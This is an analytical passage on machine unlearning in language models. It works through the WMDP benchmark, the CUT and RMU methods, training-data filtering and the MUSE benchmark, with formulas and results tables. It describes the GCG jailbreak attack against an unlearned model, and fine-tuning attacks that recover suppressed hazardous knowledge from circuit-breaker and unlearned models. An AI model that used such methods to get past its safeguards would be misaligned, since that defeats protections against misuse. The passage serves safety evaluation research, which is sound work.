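A low WMDP score is better evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if the model has not been through unlearning. In that case, ignorance is the natural explanation for the score. After unlearning, there are at least two other explanations. The model may still hold the facts but no longer connect them to the letter of the right answer, or the training may have left it unable to process any question containing certain words. This is a limitation because the benchmark's second purpose is to grade unlearning.

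A model can't get a low accuracy on WMDP just by refusing to answer. The test program gives the model a question with its four options and compares the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest score counts as the answer, whatever the model would otherwise have written.

### CUT and the direction of a novice

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the probabilities of the output text, while CUT and RMU change the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text.

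CUT starts from a contrast between two prompts. For a keyword such as "penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), a program runs the original model on "You are a novice at penetration testing" and on "You are an expert at penetration testing". It subtracts the second set of activations from the first:

$$h=a_0(\text{novice})-a_0(\text{expert})$$

where $a_0$ stands for the original model's activations at one chosen layer. The result is a direction that is supposed to lead from expertise to ignorance. Training then pushes the activations on hazardous text along it:

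$$L_{\text{forget}}=\text{mean}\,\big\lVert a(x)-\big(a_0(x)+c\,h\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the model under training, $x$ a hazardous text and $c$ a constant that sets the size of the push. A second loss holds the activations on ordinary text in place:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\text{mean}\,\big\lVert a(x)-a_0(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. CUT has several keywords for each subject and picks one of their directions at random for each training step. It measures the loss at a single layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to make the method practical for a model with 34 billion parameters.

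Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. A hazardous passage has the activation (3, −4), the novice direction is (0.02, 0.05), and $c$ is 50, the value in the paper. The push is then (1, 2.5), so the target for this passage is (4, −1.5). Another hazardous passage, with the activation (0, 2), gets the same push, so its target is (1, 4.5).

Both passages have moved by the same amount, so the difference between them is unchanged. If training reached these targets perfectly, the layer would still contain everything it had encoded about the two passages, only shifted, and a simple classifier could learn to read it. CUT's effect must therefore come from something other than an exact shift toward a novice's state, such as later layers failing to process activations so far from their usual range.

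### RMU and a random direction

RMU gives up the contrast between novice and expert. Before training, a program draws a random direction $u$ of length 1 and keeps it throughout. Every piece of hazardous text then gets the same target, that direction multiplied by $c$:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\text{mean}\,\big\lVert a(x)-c\,u\big\rVert^2$$

The retain loss is the same as before, and for both losses RMU averages over the tokens of each text.

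Take the passage at (3, −4) again. Let $u$ be (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ be 6.5, which puts the target at (3.9, 5.2). The squared error is

$$(3-3.9)^2+(-4-5.2)^2=0.81+84.64=85.45$$

If training moves the activation halfway to the target, to (3.45, 0.6), the error drops to a quarter of its starting value, about 21.4. At the target the error is zero and no longer pushes the activation, whereas gradient ascent has no such end point.

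The other passage, which started at (0, 2), also has (3.9, 5.2) as its target. Unlike CUT's formula, RMU therefore removes the differences between hazardous texts wherever training gets close to the target. The target is also longer than the first passage's original activation, 6.5 against 5. Li and colleagues connect RMU's success to this increase in length, because later layers have difficulty processing large activations from an early layer.

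The retain loss needs a large weight to balance this. Suppose an ordinary passage at (1, 2) drifts to (1.1, 2). Its squared error is only 0.01, but an $\alpha$ of 1,000 turns that into 10, which is large enough to affect training. Neither formula specifies which text is hazardous. Training has to change the model's weights so that the texts in one pile move and those in the other don't, and it will use whatever difference between the piles is easiest to learn.

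### What the methods scored

For biology, the forget text was a collection of scientific papers that included those the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, it was passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that a language model had rated at least 9 out of 10 for technical detail about attacks. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

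They used two tests for those abilities. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench has GPT-4 grade a model's conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, both open and among the best of their size at the time. These are the results in the CUT edition:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
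| with LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.4% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 54.4% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

LLMU builds on gradient ascent. SCRUB, which came from image classification, moves the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on other data. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set. All three methods damaged the model's general knowledge more than CUT did, and they were less effective at lowering its scores in biology and cybersecurity, the subjects it was supposed to forget.

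The comparison with SCRUB is less reliable than it looks, because the two results tables in the CUT edition give different MT-Bench scores for its model. The full table, used here, gives 1.43, which means the model could hardly hold a conversation, while the summary table gives 7.09, which means it was almost undamaged. The test may also have been unfair to SCRUB, which does poorly when the forget set contains only a fraction of the relevant training texts.

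CUT lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score to chance, but that score had started only 18 points above chance. The biology score started higher and fell to 29.3%, which is still slightly above chance. Random guessing on the 1,520 biology questions would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of attempts.

In the RMU version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from about 64% to 31% in biology and from 44% to 28% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score went from 58% to 57%. A random direction therefore did roughly as well as one meant to make the model resemble a novice, which fits the suspicion that the novice direction was not why CUT worked.

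### Damage to neighbouring subjects

An overall MMLU score can hide a good deal. If all 57 subjects counted equally, losing 30 points in one of them would lower the average by about half a point. The scores in the subjects closest to the hazardous ones look quite different (CUT edition again):

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | after | Yi-34B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
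| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

Both models lost essentially all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology. This knowledge belongs to the bottom level, which the benchmark's designers wanted to keep, and a nurse or biology student might ask about it. Yi-34B, the larger model, lost more in computer security than the smaller one and ended with a lower score. It also lost 15 points in general computer science, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that CUT maintains general capabilities in that area.

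Li and colleagues blame the retain set. They had collected ordinary biology papers and programming text for it, but CUT worked better with Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles, because retain texts on related subjects tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. When the only examples of what to keep are general encyclopedia articles, little in the training teaches the model to distinguish a dangerous virology paper from a first-year textbook.

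Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used CUT to unlearn harmless subjects from MMLU, with passages from open textbooks as the forget set. When Zephyr-7B unlearned physics, its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its mathematics score slipped only from 34.6% to 33.5%. When it unlearned law, its law score fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but its score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning economics lowered its econometrics score by about nine points. The damage to a neighbouring subject seems to depend mostly on how closely it resembles the one being unlearned.

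Some of this is unavoidable in cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues propose that companies give ordinary users the unlearned model and let approved people, such as security professionals and virologists, use the original. The company would then have to verify who its customers are and what they want, which is probably no easier than unlearning. Li and colleagues expect unlearning to be most useful in biology, where some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has few defensive uses.

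### Withheld questions and attacks

The benchmark rests on the assumption that a model that fails the proxy questions would also fail the truly dangerous ones. To check this, Li and colleagues privately ran both models on 122 biology questions that experts had removed during screening as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after CUT.

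The drop in the withheld scores is useful evidence, and it would have been a serious problem if they had stayed high. But the same project wrote both sets in the same four-choice form, and with 122 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The check supports extending the result from the public questions to more sensitive ones, but it doesn't test whether scores on either set predict what a model could do for an attacker over weeks of work.

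To test whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, they trained linear probes, as Lynch and colleagues did with the Harry Potter model. At every layer, they used half of the questions to train a probe to predict the right option from the activations, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. But a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out, so the model may still hold the knowledge in a more complicated form.

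They also attacked Yi-34B with a program called GCG, which searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a request when added to it. GCG succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but it had gotten only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and over seven hours. They tested one biology request and one cybersecurity request.

*The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project, concludes from this that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "altogether", whereas other safeguards teach a model to suppress it or refuse. It also says that even jailbreaking fails to bring the knowledge out. Two requests and one kind of attack are too little evidence for that claim, and other researchers later recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge. A model that had never read about a subject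 would normally give a fluent but mistaken answer, so one that produces gibberish whenever the subject comes up presumably still recognises it.

The paper itself contains evidence that unlearning did not remove the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was made, then fine-tuned it on text about computers until the loss stopped falling, and its WMDP score recovered. This text was the retain collection according to the body of the paper, but the forget set according to the chart's caption. The retain collection came from searches for harmless topics such as databases and operating systems. If the model was fine-tuned on the hazardous text in the forget set, it could have learned the knowledge again, but recovery after fine-tuning on harmless text would mean that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

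The WMDP paper states that CUT doesn't prevent relearning and that anyone who can download a model's weights can trivially restore the information. CUT was designed for closed models, which a company runs on its own computers. The company would apply unlearning just before release and again after any customer fine-tunes the model. The paper doesn't address the risk of relearning in open models.

### Shortcuts through the exam

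Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found this in *Deep Ignorance* while looking for a more reliable way to measure hazardous knowledge. They also gave three large language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. One of the models was trained on data that ended before WMDP came out, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation.

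All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right this way. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or 20 in all. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 aside as shortcut questions and kept the remaining 868 as a robust set. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which each option is scored separately by the probability the model assigns to it, corrected for length, so the model can't compare the options and pick the odd one out.

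A model that doesn't know the subject but is good at multiple-choice tests should score well above 25%, the usual target for unlearning, which is based on the assumption that a model without the knowledge would guess. If an unlearning method lowers the score to 25%, it has probably removed some of the model's test-taking ability along with its knowledge of biology, or left it unable to read the questions properly.

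### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues were looking for a safeguard for open models. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They removed documents containing hazardous knowledge from the training data, rather than removing the knowledge from a finished model, so they could measure how models trained without those documents score on WMDP. These models are the closest anyone has come to a retrained model for the benchmark.

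The filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of 6,178 technical terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program flags every document that contains at least two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to drop.

The first stage settles over 90% of the documents with a simple word search, so even the version of the filter that needed the most computation used less than 1% of the amount used for training. Some versions skip the classifier and drop every document the list flags. On a test collection that included ordinary web pages, the list alone caught 98% of the documents with hazardous knowledge, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

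They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Training had a long first phase on web pages and a short second phase with more scientific text. The "strong" filter used the word list alone in both phases, which removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the first. The "weak" filter brought in the classifier for the second phase. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions came out as follows:

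| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% |

A model that had never seen most of the hazardous documents still scored about 40%. CUT's 29% and RMU's 31% came from a different model, and CUT was tested on an earlier set of questions, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that both methods lowered scores below what ignorance of the material would produce, which Lee and colleagues call over-unlearning.

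On the robust questions, the effect of filtering shrinks to about nine points, half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The filtered models' remaining margin could come from leftover knowledge, sensible inference from general biology, or shortcuts that the screening missed. When the models had to judge each answer on its own, the filtered ones did no better than chance, which suggests that most of their remaining margin comes from seeing the options together.

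O'Brien and colleagues report no visible loss on unrelated subjects, although in their more detailed trials, removing everything the word list flagged lowered the average score on general tests by a little under one percentage point.

### How well filtering survives tampering

Li and colleagues doubted the value of filtering, partly because users could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Their own method has the same weakness, and later evidence suggests that it is much more vulnerable than filtering.

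O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that was among the best defences available. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to their original direction, while those on ordinary text stay the same. It lowered scores on the four-choice questions slightly more than filtering did. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set, using 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

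Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which contain almost nothing about biological weapons, quickly undid circuit breaking, which means that the models still had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, since they had no such knowledge to recover. Circuit breaking had thus suppressed the knowledge, while filtering had the effect that removal is supposed to have.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and point to the cost of making WMDP. The experiment is also somewhat circular, because the word list, the attack and the exam all derive from the same papers, so the filter had an unusually exact description of what to catch.

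Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. In an open-book version of the test, each question came with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, as a search tool might supply it. The filtered models did well but those with circuit breaking did badly, so combining the two defences covered more kinds of attack than either alone. Fine-tuning followed by an open-book test defeated every combination. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little by repeating information an attacker can look up. A company with a closed model could even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents, by connecting the hazardous ones only for customers it trusts.

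O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the second phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit the shortcuts. If so, a WMDP score can rise without the model learning any true facts.

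Developers must decide to filter the training data before training begins. Applying filtering to an existing model means training it again from the start, which is the expense that unlearning was meant to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a $476,000 computing contract, although the models were small and weak by commercial standards. They did not test larger models or models trained to follow instructions.

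## The MUSE benchmark of news articles and books

WMDP has no retrained model to serve as a standard, and TOFU has one only for short questions and answers about invented people. A newspaper or novelist would more likely ask a company to remove long passages of real prose. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), published in July 2024, is a benchmark for such requests. Its forget sets are BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and it has a retrained model for each.

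### What owners and deployers want

MUSE has six criteria. The first three represent the owner of the data, and the other three represent the deployer, the company that runs the model:

1. *No verbatim memorization*: the model doesn't reproduce the wording of the forget set.
2. *No knowledge memorization*: it can't answer questions about the forget set.
3. *No privacy leakage*: nobody can tell that the forget set was ever in the training data.
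4. *Utility preservation*: the model still knows what it learned from the retain set.
5. *Scalability*: unlearning still works when the forget set is large.
6. *Sustainability*: it still works after several requests in a row.

According to Lee and colleagues, TOFU covers only knowledge memorization and utility. They acknowledge that MUSE does not cover everything either. A data owner might also want a formal guarantee, or assurance that nobody can read the information from the model's internal activations, as Lynch and colleagues did with probes on the Harry Potter model. A deployer might want a model that is still easy to fine-tune.

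### The News and Books corpora

The News corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set. The base model is Llama-2-7B, which Meta released before the BBC published any of these articles.

For Books, Lee and colleagues used ICLM-7B, a research model trained without the Harry Potter novels. Llama-2 was unsuitable because its original training data probably included the novels, in which case a "retrained" version would also have learned them. The forget set contains text from the novels, and the retain set contains pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. After unlearning, the model should still retain the wiki's information about the series.

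| Text, in millions of tokens | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.8 (extended version: 3.3) | 1.1 |
| Retain set for testing | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Retain set for the unlearning methods to use | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Hold-out set | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The target model is the base model fine-tuned for five passes on the forget and retain sets. The retrained model was trained the same way, but without the forget set. Keeping the two retain sets separate is sensible because it prevents a method that trains on retain texts during unlearning from raising its utility score by training on the test texts.

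The preprint gives inconsistent sizes for the Books forget set. A comparison with TOFU lists it as 3.3 million tokens, 22 times larger than TOFU's corpus, but the dataset tables list it as 1.1 million. The extended News set has 3.3 million tokens, so the comparison probably has the wrong label. The comparison's figure for TOFU, 0.15 million tokens, also appears to be the size of the whole dataset rather than a forget set, since TOFU's largest forget set has only 400 short question-answer pairs.

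### Scores for wording and facts

*VerbMem* measures how well the model can recite. A program gives the model the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ from the forget set, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{\le l}),\,x_{>l}\big)$$

Here $F$ is the forget set, $f$ the model and ROUGE the F1 version of ROUGE-L. *KnowMem* applies the same score to answers. For a set $Q$ of questions $q$ with reference answers $a$,

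$$\text{KnowMem}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q}\text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\,a\big)$$

The results tables multiply both by 100. MUSE measures utility as KnowMem on questions about the retain set. These questions cover only BBC news or the wiki, so a model could lose the ability to do arithmetic or write French without any effect on the score. TOFU's model utility is broader because it includes questions about real authors and general facts.

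Lee and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write the questions. They gave it a 2,048-token excerpt and had it write a question that could be answered only from that excerpt, with a short phrase copied from the text as the answer. They discarded any pair whose answer didn't appear word for word in the excerpt. One question is about the share of Israel's arms imports that came from the United States between 2019 and 2023, and the answer is "69%".

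Short answers make ROUGE-L a crude measure. For another question, about who will moderate a Twitter event with Ron DeSantis, the reference answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The correct answer "David Sacks" scores 0.67, while the wrong answer "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" scores 0.50. The paper also lists a retain question for Books about the spell used to open things. It gives the answer as "Portuguese", apparently from a wiki entry on the origin of the word, so a model that names the correct spell would score zero.

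Partial credit of this kind is one reason the retrained models score well above zero on texts they never saw. On News, the retrained model scores 20.8 on VerbMem and 33.1 on KnowMem. Another reason may be that several BBC articles cover the same event, and a random split puts some of them in the forget set and others in the retain set. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) criticise evaluations for assuming that the two sets share no content, and use a news event as their example.

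An unlearned model should therefore score about 21 on VerbMem and 33 on KnowMem for News. Lee and colleagues count any score at or below the retrained model's as a success, which is looser than their own definition of unlearning. By that definition, a VerbMem score of zero is as wrong as a score of 42, because both are about 21 points from the retrained model's score.

### PrivLeak and the two ways to fail it

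The third criterion uses membership inference. For each text, a program computes Min-K% Prob, Shi and colleagues' measure based on a text's least probable tokens, and the AUC then shows how well this measure separates the forget set from the hold-out set. *PrivLeak* compares the result with the retrained model's:

$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

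The published AUC values run in the opposite direction from the usual ones. Normally, an AUC near 1 means that members are easy to recognise because the model finds them more probable. In MUSE's results, the AUC is in effect the chance that a random forget text is *less* probable than a random hold-out text. The target model has memorised the forget set, so its AUC on News is close to 0. The retrained model's AUC is 0.47, which gives this scale:

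| AUC | PrivLeak | Forget texts compared with unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −100% | Always more probable (under-unlearning) |
| 0.47 | 0% | Same as for the retrained model |
| 0.50 | +6% | Equally probable |
| 0.97 | +106% | Nearly always less probable (over-unlearning) |
| 1.00 | +113% | Always less probable |

Unlearning too little or too much can reveal that a text was in the training data. Suppose a tester has the woman's article and ten similar ones that appeared after the model's training. On a scale where a higher score means the model assigns the text a lower probability, the ten articles score between 3.8 and 4.4. In a model retrained without her article, hers might score 4.1. If it scores 1.2, the model was probably trained on it. If it scores 60, someone has trained the model to avoid that text, which a company is unlikely to do unless the text was in the training data.

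Lee and colleagues accept a PrivLeak between −5% and +5%. With an AUC of 0.47 for the retrained model, this means an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49, so a model with an AUC of 0.5, where the test does no better than chance, narrowly fails. They give confidence intervals for the ROUGE scores but not for PrivLeak, so it isn't clear whether the data are precise enough for such a narrow range.

The sign is also easy to get wrong. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the same formula but interprets positive values as under-unlearning, which would be correct for the usual direction of the AUC but is wrong for MUSE's published scores. The target model's score shows which sign means under-unlearning, because that model has unlearned nothing. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, name inconsistent metrics as one obstacle to comparing methods.

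### Eight methods

Six of the eight methods are gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with a retain loss, or with a KL penalty. The other two start from a *reinforced model*, as Eldan and Russinovich did. Here, that is the target model after ten more passes through the forget set.

*Task vectors* come from a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues on changing a model's behaviour through arithmetic on its weights. Further training on the forget set moves each weight a little, and the list of all these changes is the task vector. Subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way:

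$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_{\text{target}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{reinforced}}-\theta_{\text{target}})$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the target model and 0.56 in the reinforced model, its entry in the task vector is 0.06, and with $\alpha=1$ the unlearned model gets 0.44. The method assumes that learning the text better and unlearning it are opposite directions. This is plausible close to the target model, but a network's loss surface is curved, so a long step backwards may have a quite different effect. *NegMerge*, by Kim, Han and Choe, describes the method as highly sensitive to the training settings and combines several fine-tuned models to avoid depending on a single one.

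MUSE's version of the Harry Potter method applies a similar subtraction to the models' predictions instead of their weights. For each token, it runs both the target model and the reinforced model, takes the difference between their predictions, and subtracts $\alpha$ times that difference from the target's. Eldan and Russinovich also used a dictionary of replacement names and fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. MUSE's version does no fine-tuning after training the reinforced model. It leaves the target model's weights unchanged, so it is a form of suppression, like ULD.

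Lee and colleagues call the computation for all eight methods negligible compared with retraining. On eight A40 graphics cards, one update took between 4.1 seconds for gradient ascent and 9.1 seconds for NPO with a KL penalty. At 65,536 tokens per update, ten passes through the News forget set take about 120 updates, or about 18 minutes for the slowest method. That is negligible next to training Llama-2 from scratch, but not next to training MUSE's own retrained model, which needed only five passes through a retain set of 1.6 million tokens, about as many tokens in total as ten passes through the forget set. TOFU's rules exclude unlearning that takes this much computation relative to retraining.

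### Results on News

These are the scores in the July 2024 preprint. KnowMem appears once for the forget set, where it should fall to the retrained model's level, and once for the retain set, where it measures utility.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem (forget set) | Utility | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% |
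| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | +108.1% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +24.4% |
| NPO, retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | +105.8% |
| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8% |
| Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | +109.6% |

Gradient ascent has by far the best PrivLeak, but it also destroyed the model, and PrivLeak means little once a model's utility has collapsed. Its VerbMem score of 0.0 means that the continuations shared practically no words with the originals, not even "the" or "said", whereas the retrained model gets 20.8 largely by writing ordinary English. When a model assigns about equally low probability to all prose, membership inference has no difference to detect and the AUC ends up at 0.50, as it presumably would for a model with random weights.

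Plain NPO also scored zero on everything except PrivLeak, although Zhang and colleagues designed it to prevent this kind of collapse. The stopping rule may be partly responsible. Lee and colleagues measured utility after each pass through the forget set and stopped once it fell below the retrained model's, or after ten passes. Gradient ascent and NPO both stopped after the first pass, which is about 12 updates on News, so both models had collapsed by the time their utility was first measured. Since NPO starts out exactly like ascent, 12 updates on long articles may have been too few for the difference to matter. Lee and colleagues might have found a usable model by checking more often, but the collapse isn't unique to their experiments, as *GROM* (2026) also reports a utility of 0.00 for gradient ascent on News.

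The KL penalty kept the models usable but left most of the evidence that the articles had been in the training data. NPO with a KL penalty moved VerbMem 84% of the way from the target model's score to the retrained model's, so someone who only read the model's continuations would think it had nearly forgotten the articles. KnowMem moved 48% of the way and PrivLeak only 4%. The AUC for distinguishing forgotten articles from unseen ones was 0.02, which means that a tester given one of each could pick out the forgotten article about 98% of the time.

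With a retain loss added to NPO, the model could hardly recite any of the forgotten articles (1.2), but it still answered questions about them fairly well (54.6), and better than questions about the articles it was supposed to keep (40.5). This might satisfy a newspaper that only wanted to stop verbatim copying, but not the woman, because the model could still tell a customer that she had gone bankrupt. This result is the clearest case for measuring wording and facts separately.

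Its PrivLeak of +105.8% is a failure in the other direction, and gradient ascent with a retain loss failed the same way. In the preprint's charts, the Min-K% Prob axis extends to about 80 for that model, compared with about 5 for the target and retrained models. The retain loss keeps ordinary news text probable while ascent continues to make the forget set less probable, so the gap between them widens and the forgotten articles become easy to identify. With the KL penalty, however, the forget texts were still more probable than unseen ones after ten passes.

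Task vectors had almost no effect. VerbMem went from 58.4 to 57.2, and KnowMem rose slightly, though well within its margin of error. The utility score for task vectors, 55.8, is the only one that matches the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues list the chosen $\alpha$ as $2^9$ (512). Subtracting 512 times the effect of ten passes of training should have changed the model drastically, so $\alpha$ may be scaled differently in their implementation, or something may have gone wrong. I would be wary of concluding from this result that task vectors don't work.

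*Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead computes the vector starting from a checkpoint saved before the model first saw the forget set, so that the vector captures what the model learns when it first trains on that data. Checkpoints close to the final model worked best, but even some from a trillion tokens earlier were useful. Like SISA, the method requires the company to have kept such a checkpoint.

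The Harry Potter method scored close to the retrained model on VerbMem and well below it on KnowMem, but it halved utility. The preprint labels the method's PrivLeak of +109.6% as under-unlearning. This label must be a mistake, since the same paper gives an AUC of 1.00 for this model, meaning that the model assigned every forgotten article a lower probability than the unseen ones.

Several statements in the text don't fit the table either. Lee and colleagues write that all methods reduced utility by 24.2% to 100%, but on News, the two methods with a KL penalty lost 17% to 19% relative to the retrained model, and task vectors lost nothing. In the introduction, they call task vectors especially effective at removing memorization, but task vectors removed hardly any. They write in the abstract that only one algorithm avoids severe privacy leakage, and they kept that sentence for the ICLR conference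 in April 2025. The algorithm can only be gradient ascent on News, where its privacy leakage of 5.2% is just outside the accepted band and the resulting model can't write.

### Results on Books

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem (forget set) | Utility | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5% |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% |
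| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −26.5% |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | −30.8% |
| NPO, KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5% |
| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | −57.5% |
| Harry Potter method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | +56.5% |

The target model could recite the novels almost perfectly. NPO with a KL penalty brought both memorization scores close to the retrained model's but reduced the target model's utility by a third. *GROM* attributes the difficulty of Books to the wiki describing the same fictional world as the novels. Many facts appear in both, so a method that removes a fact from the novels will tend to remove it from the wiki material too.

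The Harry Potter method reduced recitation and preserved utility well here, but the model still answered questions about the novels almost as well as before (55.7, down from 59.4). Lynch and colleagues had found something similar in Eldan and Russinovich's released model. The method tested here differs a good deal from the one used to make that model, but both rely on words that a reinforced model predicts more strongly.

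Utility losses on Books look worse when measured against the retrained model, as the preprint does. The target model scored 66.9, while the retrained model, perhaps because it had only the wiki to learn, scored 74.5. By this measure, the target model shows a 10% loss before any unlearning. The gap also means that the stopping rule, taken literally, would end every run on Books after one pass unless utility first rose by about eight points, yet the published results for the KL penalty come from the fourth and fifth passes.

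All the methods except the Harry Potter method have a negative PrivLeak on Books, which the preprint labels as under-unlearning. That label is odd for gradient ascent and plain NPO, because neither model could produce anything from the novels. The retrained model's AUC is a likelier explanation for their scores. It was at most 0.64, because the Harry Potter method scored +56.5% and no AUC can exceed 1. If it was near that limit, the forget passages must be somewhat harder to predict than the hold-out passages even for a model that has read neither. A collapsed model with an AUC of 0.50 would then score about −22%, close to the −24% and −25% in the table. In that case, these two scores reflect a difference between the two sets of passages rather than remaining memory of the novels.

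### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

For the last two criteria, Lee and colleagues used the extended News set and the six methods based on gradient ascent and NPO. To test scalability, they applied these methods to forget sets of 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the forget set grew.

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO had no utility left at 0.8 million tokens, so the test is informative only for the four methods that use retain texts. One pass through 3.3 million tokens takes about 50 updates, compared with 12 for 0.8 million. If the number of passes was similar, the models with more text to forget also trained for longer, which could account for part of the damage.

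MUSE tests sustainability by dividing the 3.3 million tokens into four parts of about 0.8 million each and unlearning them one after another, each time starting from the model left by the previous request. Utility tended to fall significantly as the number of requests grew. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues likewise write that successive requests often worsen the loss of utility.

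Jang and colleagues had found that sequential unlearning harmed the model less than unlearning everything at once, but each of their requests covered only 6,400 tokens. A MUSE request is about 125 times larger. A single newspaper article is much closer in size to one of Jang and colleagues' requests, while a publisher's archive is closer to a MUSE request or even larger.

Both tests measure only utility. They show that the models got worse at answering questions about the retained articles, but not whether a larger forget set is harder to forget, or whether the articles from the first request stayed forgotten after the fourth. A company that receives thousands of requests a year would need to know both.

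## Whether the benchmark scores show forgetting

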